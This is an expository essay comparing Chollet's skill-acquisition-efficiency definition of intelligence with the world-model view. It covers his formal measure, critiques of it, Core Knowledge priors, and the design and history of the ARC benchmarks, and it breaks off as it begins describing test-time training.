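# Chollet's skill-acquisition definition of intelligence, the world-model view, and what each asks of a benchmark

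## What the two views claim and the terms they use

The skill-acquisition view and the world-model view are two accounts of intelligence that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use to decide what to build and how to test it. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed the first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). On this view, a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. A program that plays one game very well after unlimited practice, or because its builders wrote the strategy into it, is skilled at that game but may have little intelligence.

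The best-known advocate of the second view is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). On this view, an intelligent system has an internal model of how the world works and uses it to predict, reason and plan. LeCun treats common sense as a collection of such models that people use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. For example, a driver who has never driven on snow but knows it is slippery can foresee a skid and slow down. The idea is much older than LeCun's version. In the 1940s, the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whom Quanta Magazine quotes, argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting.

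### What a benchmark rewards

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a scoring rule and a set of problems whose correct outcomes the testers know. Research groups can compare their systems because every team faces the same problems and can easily repeat the test. Competitions of this kind have driven much of the field's progress. Chollet mentions ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles.

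Teams work towards a benchmark's score and can neglect whatever it leaves out. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, the winning programs are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. Anyone who wants to benchmark intelligence therefore needs to define it first, because the definition determines which behaviour should earn points.

Chess is the standard example of why a machine's skill at one task may not show general intelligence. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but by Chollet's account neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything except similar board games. The researchers had relied on an inference that holds for people. Nobody is born knowing chess,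 so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, goes as far as to say that the team behind Deep Blue actually defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

Intelligence tests made for people have the same weakness. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines to answer the kinds of questions they had seen in IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo reports that it averaged about 96 over twelve tests, within the normal human range, and Sanghi and Dowe were clear that it was not intelligent.

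### Tasks a machine can do and tasks nobody prepared it for

The disagreement over what to reward goes back to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans". Under this description, an evaluator can list such tasks and check how well machines do them. John McCarthy described AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which treats intelligence as a property of the machine and doesn't specify the tasks.

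Chollet contrasts Minsky's definition of AI with a stronger one, in which AI means making machines that do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". He presents this as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but the wording comes from Hernández-Orallo, who introduced it as a step beyond what McCarthy had said. The contrast with Minsky is still broadly fair, because McCarthy argued for generality when few others did, though he expected it to come from better stores of knowledge. If what matters is how a machine handles tasks it hasn't been prepared for, a published list of tasks is a poor test, because developers can prepare their systems for everything on it.

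Many other definitions fall between these two. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 of them from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

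Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention learning, which they regard as implicit because an agent that could not learn would fail in many environments. Chollet wants learning stated explicitly. He reads their definition as combining skill ("achieve goals") with generality ("a wide range of environments"), and he thinks the field has mostly measured skill. Chollet's view and the world-model view both have forerunners in Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is close to Chollet's view, and Mike Anderson's definition includes having "knowledge of the world".

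Skill here means how well a system performs a given task at a given moment. Skill-acquisition efficiency is how much skill it gains on new tasks relative to the knowledge and experience it needed to gain it. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one needs ten practice games and the other needs ten thousand. A score taken after this practice would measure their equal skill but not the first program's much greater efficiency.

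### The blue-tile game

A small invented game helps explain the remaining terms. The game takes place in a room laid out as a five-by-five grid of squares. The player starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time. The exit is in the top right corner, with a wall on the square to its left and a closed gate on the square below it. Stepping on a blue tile in the bottom right corner opens the gate permanently.

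The terms in the table come from the study of decision-making over time, where an agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a robot or a program.

| Term | Meaning | In the blue-tile game |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings in which the agent acts, including their rules | The room with its wall, tile and gate |
| Task | What the agent has to achieve there | Reach the exit |
| State | The facts at one moment that bear on what can happen next | The player's square, and whether the gate is open |
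| Action | A move available to the agent | One step up, down, left or right |
| Environment dynamics | The rules that fix what state follows from each state and action | Steps move the player, walls and closed gates block, the tile opens the gate |
| Policy | A rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action | "Four steps right, then four steps up" |
| World model | The agent's internal representation of the environment dynamics, usable for prediction and planning | Knowledge of what steps, walls, gate and tile do |

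One environment can hold many tasks. For example, "Step on the tile and return to the start" would be a different task in the same room. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the policy and the environment dynamics as probabilities. A policy, π(action | history, task), is the chance of each action given everything the agent has seen and done so far and what it has to achieve. The environment dynamics, p(next state | state, action, environment), are the chance of each next state given the present one and the action taken. In the blue-tile game nothing is random, so each of these chances is 0 or 1. A policy therefore yields actions, while a world model yields predictions. The table uses "world model" in a narrow sense, but Zhu warns that researchers use the term loosely, for video generators and learned simulators among other things, and that some see a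 model of the world hidden inside any good policy.

Two players enter the room. The memoriser has learned one sequence by heart, four steps right and then four steps up. The modeller has explored the room and worked out what the tile does. When asked to reach the exit, the modeller tries out moves mentally, finds that the route through the gate crosses the tile, and makes the same moves as the memoriser.

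Both players win in eight moves, the fewest possible, so a benchmark of this one room would rank them equal whether it scored wins or moves. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about game-like benchmarks that score only success at a task, because a high score may come from a memorised policy. At least three changes would separate the players.

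In a new layout, the tile is in the top left corner. The memoriser walks right four times and up twice, then stands in front of a closed gate. The modeller goes up to the tile, comes back down one row, crosses to the gate and is out in ten moves. But a memoriser could pass this test too, because the tile can lie on only 21 squares of the room and 21 stored routes would cover them all. Chollet makes the general point with a look-up table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. A new layout is therefore good evidence only if it is new to both the player and whoever trained the player. Chollet calls success under that condition developer-aware generalization.

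AI systems now solve nearly all of the first edition of *ARC*, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that has found a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related applications.

**A changed rule.** In this variant, the room is the same, but the gate opens only after the player has stepped on the tile twice. Both players fail at first, since the modeller's model is now wrong. The modeller expects the gate to open on the fourth move and sees that it hasn't, which suggests investigating the tile. The memoriser knows only a list of steps and expects nothing of the gate, so it doesn't notice the change until it walks into the gate on the seventh move. Having a model helps the modeller recover from the change but doesn't prevent the initial failure.

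Suppose both players are asked whether anyone could reach the original exit without touching the tile. The answer is no, but the winning run alone doesn't show this, because the gate opened on the fourth move and a timer could have done the same. The modeller can answer because the gate stayed shut for much longer than four moves during the earlier wandering. Warrier and colleagues call this an environment-level query, a question whose answer depends on the environment's rules as a whole and not on one observed run.

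### A measure and a mechanism

To compare the two players, someone who follows Chollet would put both in rooms they had never seen and record how quickly each became good at them, allowing for what they knew at the start. Someone who follows LeCun would ask what each player expects to happen next and whether those expectations guide the player's moves. The skill-acquisition view is mainly about how to measure intelligence, and the world-model view is mainly about what it is made of. A person can accept both, just as one can measure a car's fuel consumption and also describe its engine.

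There is good evidence that LeCun sees it roughly this way. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-signed, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose to measure AI by how quickly it acquires new skills. They call their definition "most similar to Chollet's", though they refuse to call this ability general and see no reason to use human performance as the yardstick. The paper presents world models as a promising means to fast adaptation, but its definition prescribes no architecture. Chollet's benchmark series also draws on the idea of a world model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest benchmark in the series, scores systems by how few actions they need in an unfamiliar game, on the grounds that a system trying options blindly is less intelligent than one that "quickly forms a model of the environment" and plans with it.

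*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both capture success at adapting without specifying which internal organisation makes that success intelligent "rather than accidental". The objection has some force against a single success, as the memoriser shows, but less against success in one unfamiliar environment after another, which is hard to achieve by accident. And if a measure required a particular internal organisation, researchers could not use it to find out whether another kind works better.

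It is harder to say whether the views also conflict. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the world model as the hallmark of adaptation from few or no examples. If they are right, the two views will generally identify the same systems as intelligent and differ mainly in emphasis. They would disagree about a system that learned new skills quickly without a world model. They would also disagree about a system that had a world model but could not use it to learn new skills, such as a player who could say exactly what the blue tile does in any room but could not find the way out.

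## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in gaining skills

The memoriser wins the blue-tile game with a stored list of eight moves. The winning run would look the same whether a programmer typed in that list or a machine found it by trying millions of routes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet describes these as two ways to "buy" skill, the first with prior knowledge and the second with training data. Developers with unlimited amounts of both can reach any level of skill, so he concludes that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence.

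### Skill that developers can buy

Deep Blue's skill came almost entirely from knowledge that its builders put in. Chollet's look-up table (a hashtable) is the opposite extreme, because it starts with almost no knowledge and gets its skill from stored examples. Adding entries makes the table more skilful at its one task but doesn't change its ability to generalise, which depends only on the rule for judging which situations are similar.

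Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like such a table. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chess also allows a shortcut. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell observed that people use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play it. General abilities are enough to master chess, but they aren't necessary, because a program can win by searching through possible moves.

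Chollet explains such cases by distinguishing intelligence, which is a process, from skill, which is its product. Suppose an engineer studies one type of IQ question and writes a program to answer it. The engineer has shown intelligence and could do the same for many other problems. The program contains only the result, and Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. He applies the same distinction to the "AI effect", the writer Pamela McCorduck's term for critics' habit of saying that a machine isn't thinking whenever it masters something new. He thinks the critics have a point, because the researchers did the thinking.

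A machine that learns is a harder case, since it may be carrying out the process itself. To find out, an evaluator has to know three quantities, which Chollet includes in his definition of a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope (a set of tasks). Priors are the task-relevant information the system already holds. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the behaviour needed at test time differs from the simplest behaviour that succeeded in training.

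### Tasks, systems and skill programs

The formal version has three main parts. A task produces situations, scores the responses to them and returns feedback. In the blue-tile game, a situation could be a room with the tile on some square, and a response could be a list of moves, scored 1 if it leads to the exit and 0 if not. A skill program turns situations into responses. The memoriser's list is a very simple skill program that gives the same response to every room. An intelligent system produces skill programs and changes itself based on the feedback. For a neural network, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program.

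Training repeats a cycle:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system produces a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be full, partial or empty.
5. The system updates itself, and so does the task.

Chollet calls the resulting sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. The intelligent system helps shape it, because its responses can affect what comes next. In the evaluation phase after training, the last skill program responds to a separate series of situations. The program is frozen, and the intelligent system takes no further part. Skill is the average total score over all the ways the evaluation could go, and a program solves the task if its skill reaches a chosen threshold.

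This evaluation phase is a theoretical device and doesn't correspond to a school exam. A child in an exam keeps thinking and adapting, so Chollet would model the exam as more training, with empty feedback. For simplicity, he also assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in priors, though he says the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning.

### Measuring information by program length

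Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, which he writes as H, as a common unit for comparing priors, experience and difficulty. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself.

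Relative complexity, *H(a | b)*, is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b* as input. This length is small if *b* contains most of what is needed to produce *a*. Programs are strings too, so *H* can express how much one program helps in writing another.

Two programs matter for generalization difficulty (GD). The "solution" is the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation. The "training solution" is the shortest skill program that does as well as possible in training. In its first version, the definition is:

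GD = H(solution | training solution) ÷ H(solution)

Suppose all training in the blue-tile game takes place in the original room. The training solution is then the list "four steps right, four steps up". If the evaluation uses the same room, the list already works and GD is about 0. If the evaluation can put the tile on any of 21 squares, the solution has to find the tile, go to it and then go to the gate. The list is little help in writing such a program, so GD is close to 1.

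Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he adds that the difficulty is zero when the training solution also succeeds in the evaluation. His verbal definition of priors contains a similar slip.

Chollet illustrates the idea with three points on a line. The training data are a point at −0.75 labeled False and a point at 0.15 labeled True. One of the shortest programs that fits both is "x is greater than 0". The evaluation point, at −0.1, is labeled True, so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the True point and 0.65 from the False one.

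The longer program succeeds only because it relies on nearby points sharing a label, which happens to be true here. If the label at −0.1 had been False, the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong, and the generalization difficulty would have been zero. The training data alone are therefore not enough to work out the difficulty.

Chollet concludes that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past omits everything that was useless then, though some of it may become useful later. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible. Such a child would cope badly with new situations, which is why education includes games and knowledge with no immediate use.

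The first version of GD takes no account of what the developers built in. For developer-aware generalization, Chollet adds the initial system as a second input:

GD = H(solution | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

If a developer has built most of the solution into the system, little of it remains unexplained, so GD is low even if the system has never encountered the evaluation situations.

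Chollet also sorts generalization into informal grades. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position doesn't generalize at all, since nothing in the game is new to it. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly. People show extreme generalization, because they can handle entirely new kinds of task. In 2019, he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad grade.

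### From priors and experience to the formula

Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the initial system supplies:

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] ÷ H(solution)

Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects P. A system that contained an encyclopedia would have low priors for the blue-tile game unless the encyclopedia helped it find tiles and gates.

Experience (E) is a sum over the steps of training. At each step, it counts how much the new data could reduce what the system still lacks:

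E = sum over steps of [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data)] ÷ H(solution)

What counts as new depends on the learner. Chollet compares a fast learner that absorbs everything it needs in the first ten steps of a 100-step curriculum with a slow learner that needs all 100. The last 90 steps count toward the slow learner's experience but not the fast learner's, because they contain nothing new to the fast learner.

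The full formula combines these quantities:

Intelligence = average over tasks in scope of [ω × θ × sum over curricula C of (Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E))]

| Part | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| GD | Developer-aware generalization difficulty | Tasks that demand more adaptation count for more |
| P + E | All the relevant information the system had or received | The more information a system uses, the lower its score |
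| Pr(C) | Probability of each curriculum after which the system solves the task | A learner that succeeds only sometimes scores lower |
| θ | The skill threshold for the task | Reaching a higher threshold counts for more |
| ω | The value the evaluator places on solving the task | Tasks with no value drop out |

In a second version of the formula, Chollet replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. In both versions, better teaching raises the score, because the system then reaches the required skill more often or with less experience. He accepts this consequence. He notes that the formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. An evaluator could add computing power, time, energy or risk, although he expects that a system that needs little information will often save energy and avoid risk too.

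### Three learners compared

This example has a single task, whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. To keep the arithmetic simple, ω and θ are both 1, and the only possible curriculum always leads to success. The score is then GD ÷ (P + E). The figures in the table are invented.

| Learner | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
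| Preloaded | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The quick learner and the slow learner both start with 200 bits of the solution and lack the other 800. The quick learner retains all the relevant information it receives, so it needs only 800 bits. The slow learner loses much of the relevant information, which counts as new when it receives it again. By the end, it has received 1,800 bits, and its score is half the quick learner's.

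The preloaded learner starts with 900 bits and needs 100 more, so its P + E is 1, the same as the quick learner's. Its score is low because its built-in knowledge and the training solution together leave only 50 bits unexplained, which makes GD low. In general, GD can't be much higher than 1 − P, since it excludes whatever the initial system supplies. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the score mainly by making the task easier, which reduces the numerator.

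There is a reason P + E never falls below 1 in the table. It applies to a deterministic learner (one that makes no random changes to itself) that ends its training with the shortest solution.

1. At the start, the learner lacks some number of bits, m. Its priors supply the other 1,000 − m.
2. At each step, the learner computes its next state from its present state and the new data. Its next state can't contain anything about the solution that was in neither of them.
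3. The number of missing bits therefore falls at each step by no more than the experience counted for that step, apart from a small overhead.
4. By the end, the number of missing bits has fallen from m to about 0, so the total experience is at least about m.
5. Priors and experience together come to at least about (1,000 − m) + m = 1,000 bits, which is 1 after division by the length of the solution.

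The minimum may not hold if any of these assumptions is false. A learner that makes random changes to itself may find part of the solution by luck. One that reaches a very different strategy may have little of the information that P and E measure, because both refer only to the shortest solution. The result also requires the total overhead to be small compared with the solution.

Where the minimum holds, the highest possible value of GD ÷ (P + E) is about GD. Even an ideal learner can't extract more of the solution than its priors and data contain, but it can keep information that the simplest training solution would discard.

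### Whether anyone could calculate the score

No program can compute H for every string, and Gurevich (2024) proves in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H for every string. The length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity. Further searching may lower that limit, but in general nobody can tell how far it is from the true value. Upper limits are not much help with P and E, which depend on differences between complexities, because an error in either term can make the result too high or too low.

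Gurevich's second objection is that GD depends on the programming language used to measure length. As Chollet notes, changing the language changes H by at most a constant. But GD is a ratio, and adding the same constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, GD is 1/100 in one language but 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in another language where every complexity is a million bits greater.

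Gurevich grants that researchers could in principle agree on one carefully chosen language. Nobody would choose a language that adds a million bits to everything. But a difference of a few hundred bits between two sensible languages could also change GD a great deal if a puzzle's solution is only a few hundred bits long.

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which also relies on algorithmic complexity, faces the same difficulty. In *Universal Intelligence*, they reply that a definition differs from a practical test. For example, mathematicians can define a random sequence as one without any regularity, even though no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. Legg and Veness later took up the practical problem, which they called "not straightforward", in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

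Chollet likewise hoped for a computable approximation. He planned to estimate the difficulty of tasks from human performance and check whether the estimates agreed with approximate values of GD. *ARC-AGI-3* has since used program length in a simpler way, to check that its games differ from one another. It treats two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

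Gurevich points out that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism and concludes that it serves better as inspiration than as a foundation. That seems right, since Chollet's own test, ARC, reports the share of puzzles solved, and he lists its failure to quantify generalization among its weaknesses. The objections count against using the formula to measure intelligence, but not against the argument that a test has to control for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. An evaluator can control for all three without calculating any of them exactly.

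### Core Knowledge as a shared starting point

An evaluator who can't measure priors exactly can try to hold them constant. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and stating in full which priors a test assumes. Every test has to assume some. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner can do better than chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it faces.

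Chollet wants a test of human-like intelligence to rest on the assumptions people are born with. He leaves out reflexes, which are specific to the human body, and innate ways of learning, which he regards as part of intelligence itself. That leaves innate knowledge about the world, for which he turns to the theory of Core Knowledge, associated with the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke.

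*Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) describes four systems. The first represents objects, which move as connected wholes along continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. The second represents agents, which pursue goals by efficient means. The third represents roughly how many things there are and supports comparison, addition and subtraction. The fourth represents the distances and angles between surfaces, and people and animals use it to get their bearings.

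The evidence comes from infants, animals, and adults in different cultures. For example, the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers above three. Yet Mundurukú adults without mathematical instruction can add and subtract large numbers approximately.

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes how psychologists test what infants perceive. Four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind another object until they began to lose interest. The experimenters then removed the object and showed either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked at both for equally long, which suggests they had no expectation about the hidden part. When the visible ends had moved back and forth together, infants' looking times indicated that they had perceived a single rod.

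The list of systems is not settled. Kinzler and Spelke suggested a possible fifth, for social partners, and Spelke now counts at least six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Chollet used four and acknowledged that psychologists had not established the exact set.

Counting is a more specific problem. On Kinzler and Spelke's account, the innate sense of number is imprecise, especially for larger numbers. Children's ideas of number change when they learn to count. ARC puzzles that require exact counting, with quantities up to about ten, therefore draw on something that people have to learn.

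### Whose tasks count

The evaluator chooses the value ω, and that choice can determine which system is rated more intelligent. Suppose one system scores 0.6 on navigation puzzles and 0.2 on word puzzles, and another scores the reverse. An evaluator who values navigation more will rate the first system higher, and nothing in the formula shows that this evaluator is wrong. Chollet calls these values subjective. For human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks that don't.

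Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid such choices. In *Universal Intelligence*, they define the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, which is at most 1. K is algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

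Deep Blue scores low on both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's, for different reasons. Legg and Hutter's formula gives very little weight to chess, a single complex environment, and Deep Blue fails in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Under Chollet's formula, Deep Blue scores low because its builders supplied the solution. A program whose builders had supplied solutions to a vast number of environments would do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts reward regardless of how the agent gets it, but badly on Chollet's.

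Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale of intelligence. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on Venus, and people's mental abilities are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that a human-centred frame of reference is "necessary" because human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

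Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition anthropocentric. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject humans as the standard. Chollet's argument shows that a comparison needs a scope, but not that the scope has to be human. Nothing in the formula refers to people, and the restriction to human tasks is a decision about which benchmark to build. Someone interested in octopuses or warehouse robots could set ω to suit them, as long as every system in the comparison faced the same tasks.

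Legg and Hutter also made a choice when they weighted environments by simplicity in their measure. The measure may not match ordinary judgements of intelligence either. They suspect people might not score very highly on it compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

### Whether efficiency is all there is to intelligence

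Gurevich accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as "a manifestation of intelligence" but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, agreed that Chollet has a model but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since people use the word "intelligence" for so many things.

Chen offers more specific counterexamples. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so on this definition intelligence would decline with age. AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, so they would count as far more intelligent than people. Learning rates also change as a student progresses. One student may learn quickly up to 90% mastery and then slow down, while another starts slowly and is faster after that point.

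Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. Chen takes Chollet to assume unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula counts all relevant new data against the learner. A system that quickly memorises a huge number of items isn't efficient in his sense if it needed all of them to gain a modest skill. The formula also doesn't assume a constant rate of learning. It compares how much information learners need to reach a fixed threshold, and the choice of threshold matters because the first student might score higher at 80% and the second at 99%.

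The example of children is harder to answer. Chollet's formula does not count knowledge itself as intelligence, so children score higher than adults if they gain more skill from less information. Yet most people would not say that a knowledgeable adult is less intelligent than a six-year-old.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* raises a related objection to treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence. It defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy dissipated. A system that pauses its learning has zero efficiency during the pause, but its intelligence doesn't fall to zero. Chollet's measure can allow for a pause because it describes what a system achieves when it trains. But he would class a system that could never learn again as a skill program, however able it was.

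Chollet can accept some mismatch between his definition and everyday language because he wants the definition to guide research and help people design tests. He says that it is not the "one true" definition, that it doesn't capture all facets of intelligence, and that many others may be valid in other contexts. Objections about ordinary usage therefore matter little, unless someone uses a score to argue that a machine is or isn't intelligent in the everyday sense.

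Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current generative AI is already artificial general intelligence because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under one based on skill acquisition.

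## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: testing rule-finding from a few examples

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula, so he tried to design a test that controls them. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) together with his definition in 2019. Its developers now call it ARC-AGI-1 because other AI benchmarks use the name ARC. They released a harder edition, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In both, the solver works out an unstated rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case.

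The 2019 corpus has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 in a public evaluation set and 200 in a private one. A puzzle usually has one test input and about three demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with its output grid. Grids are up to 30 squares on each side, and each square is one of ten colours. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its size, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts per test input, and later competitions allow two.

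### A puzzle worked by hand

This invented puzzle is a smaller version of one of Chollet's. The demonstrations are rows of six squares, listed from left to right. The test input is a column, listed from top to bottom.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red, black, black, black, blue, black | black, black, black, red, blue, black |
| Demonstration 2 | black, black, blue, black, black, red | black, black, blue, red, black, black |
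| Demonstration 3 | blue, black, black, red, black, black | blue, red, black, black, black, black |
| Test | red, black, black, black, black, blue | ? |

After the first demonstration, the rule could be "move red three squares to the right". The second demonstration rules this out, because red moves two squares to the left. But red has ended on the fourth square both times, so "put red on the fourth square" still fits. The third demonstration rules that out too, because red ends on the second square. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits all three, and puts red on the fifth square of the column, just above blue.

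A program that can only slide squares along a row would also fit the demonstrations but fail the test. If it is the shortest program that fits the demonstrations, the puzzle has some generalization difficulty in Chollet's sense. People find the column easy because they already think in terms of objects that move and stop on contact, which is part of Core Knowledge.

### ARC against Chollet's requirements

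Chollet lists requirements for an ideal intelligence benchmark and acknowledges that ARC doesn't meet all of them. One is validity, meaning that success on the test should predict success at other things. In 2019 there was no evidence that success on ARC did. Chollet argued that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do across cognitive tasks, and that a machine that solved ARC would be able to do a similar range of tasks. This is an inference from people to machines, like the one that failed for chess. He called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's hopes for chess research, which were not met.

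The test should also be reliable, so that different researchers who evaluate the same system get the same result. Fixed puzzles with exact answers help. But the competitions used only 100 private puzzles, and for a system that can solve half of all such puzzles, the random choice of 100 gives a standard error of five percentage points. Scores also depend on computing power. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say that a score applies to a method only at a given computing budget, since any method based on search does better with more computing power. They estimated that a method then scoring about 42% could reach 85% by trying some 100 million programs per puzzle.

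Neither the system nor its developers should have seen the test tasks. ARC comes close to meeting this requirement. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The private set also stays hidden. But four competitions reused the same 100 private puzzles, and each of the about 10,000 scores reported to contestants could reveal a little about them. The organisers also can't test a commercial model without sending puzzles to its owner, so they keep a separate "semi-private" set for this. Chollet doesn't say how much generalization the puzzles demand, only that he was aiming for the broad grade.

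An ideal benchmark would control for experience, so that nobody could get a high score just by using unlimited training data. ARC limits the number of demonstrations for each puzzle, and Chollet tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to mass-produce, but he could not limit what a system learned beforehand. By 2024, researchers had released a collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like puzzles.

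ARC does better on declaring its priors, since Chollet lists the parts of Core Knowledge that it draws on, down to details such as symmetry and being inside or outside a shape. But the list describes what the puzzles require, and a solver may know much more. ARC doesn't lower a language model's score for the extra knowledge it gained from training on much of the internet.

The last requirement is fairness to humans and machines. ARC needs no language or schooling beyond simple counting, and people can attempt it without practice. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, though they may not have been typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the human scores, cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation set.

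The official score measures accuracy, so the benchmark addresses the efficiency in Chollet's formula only through its design, which tries to limit preparation, and through the costs that the organisers report separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, run by the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded, plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle. That cost is a poor substitute for priors and experience because it covers only the computing used during the test, so a system that has trained on a million similar puzzles may still be very cheap to run.

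Chollet suggested a more direct measure in 2019. A solver would request new examples of a puzzle until it could reliably solve any of them, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't use this method, though ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in an unfamiliar game.

### Program search and test-time training

The first ARC competition took place on Kaggle in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. In this method, a computer tries combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into the right output, and applies them to the test input. The search becomes impractical for complicated rules because they take more steps, and each step multiplies the number of possible programs. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible programs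 of two steps and 100 million of four.

No neural network scored above 1% in that competition. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC score had risen only to about 34%. Chollet and his co-authors saw this as evidence that the models were gaining skill from more training data without getting better at unfamiliar tasks.

The breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training, in which a network continues to learn during the test:

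1. Before the test, developers train a language model on ARC puzzles and many similar ones.
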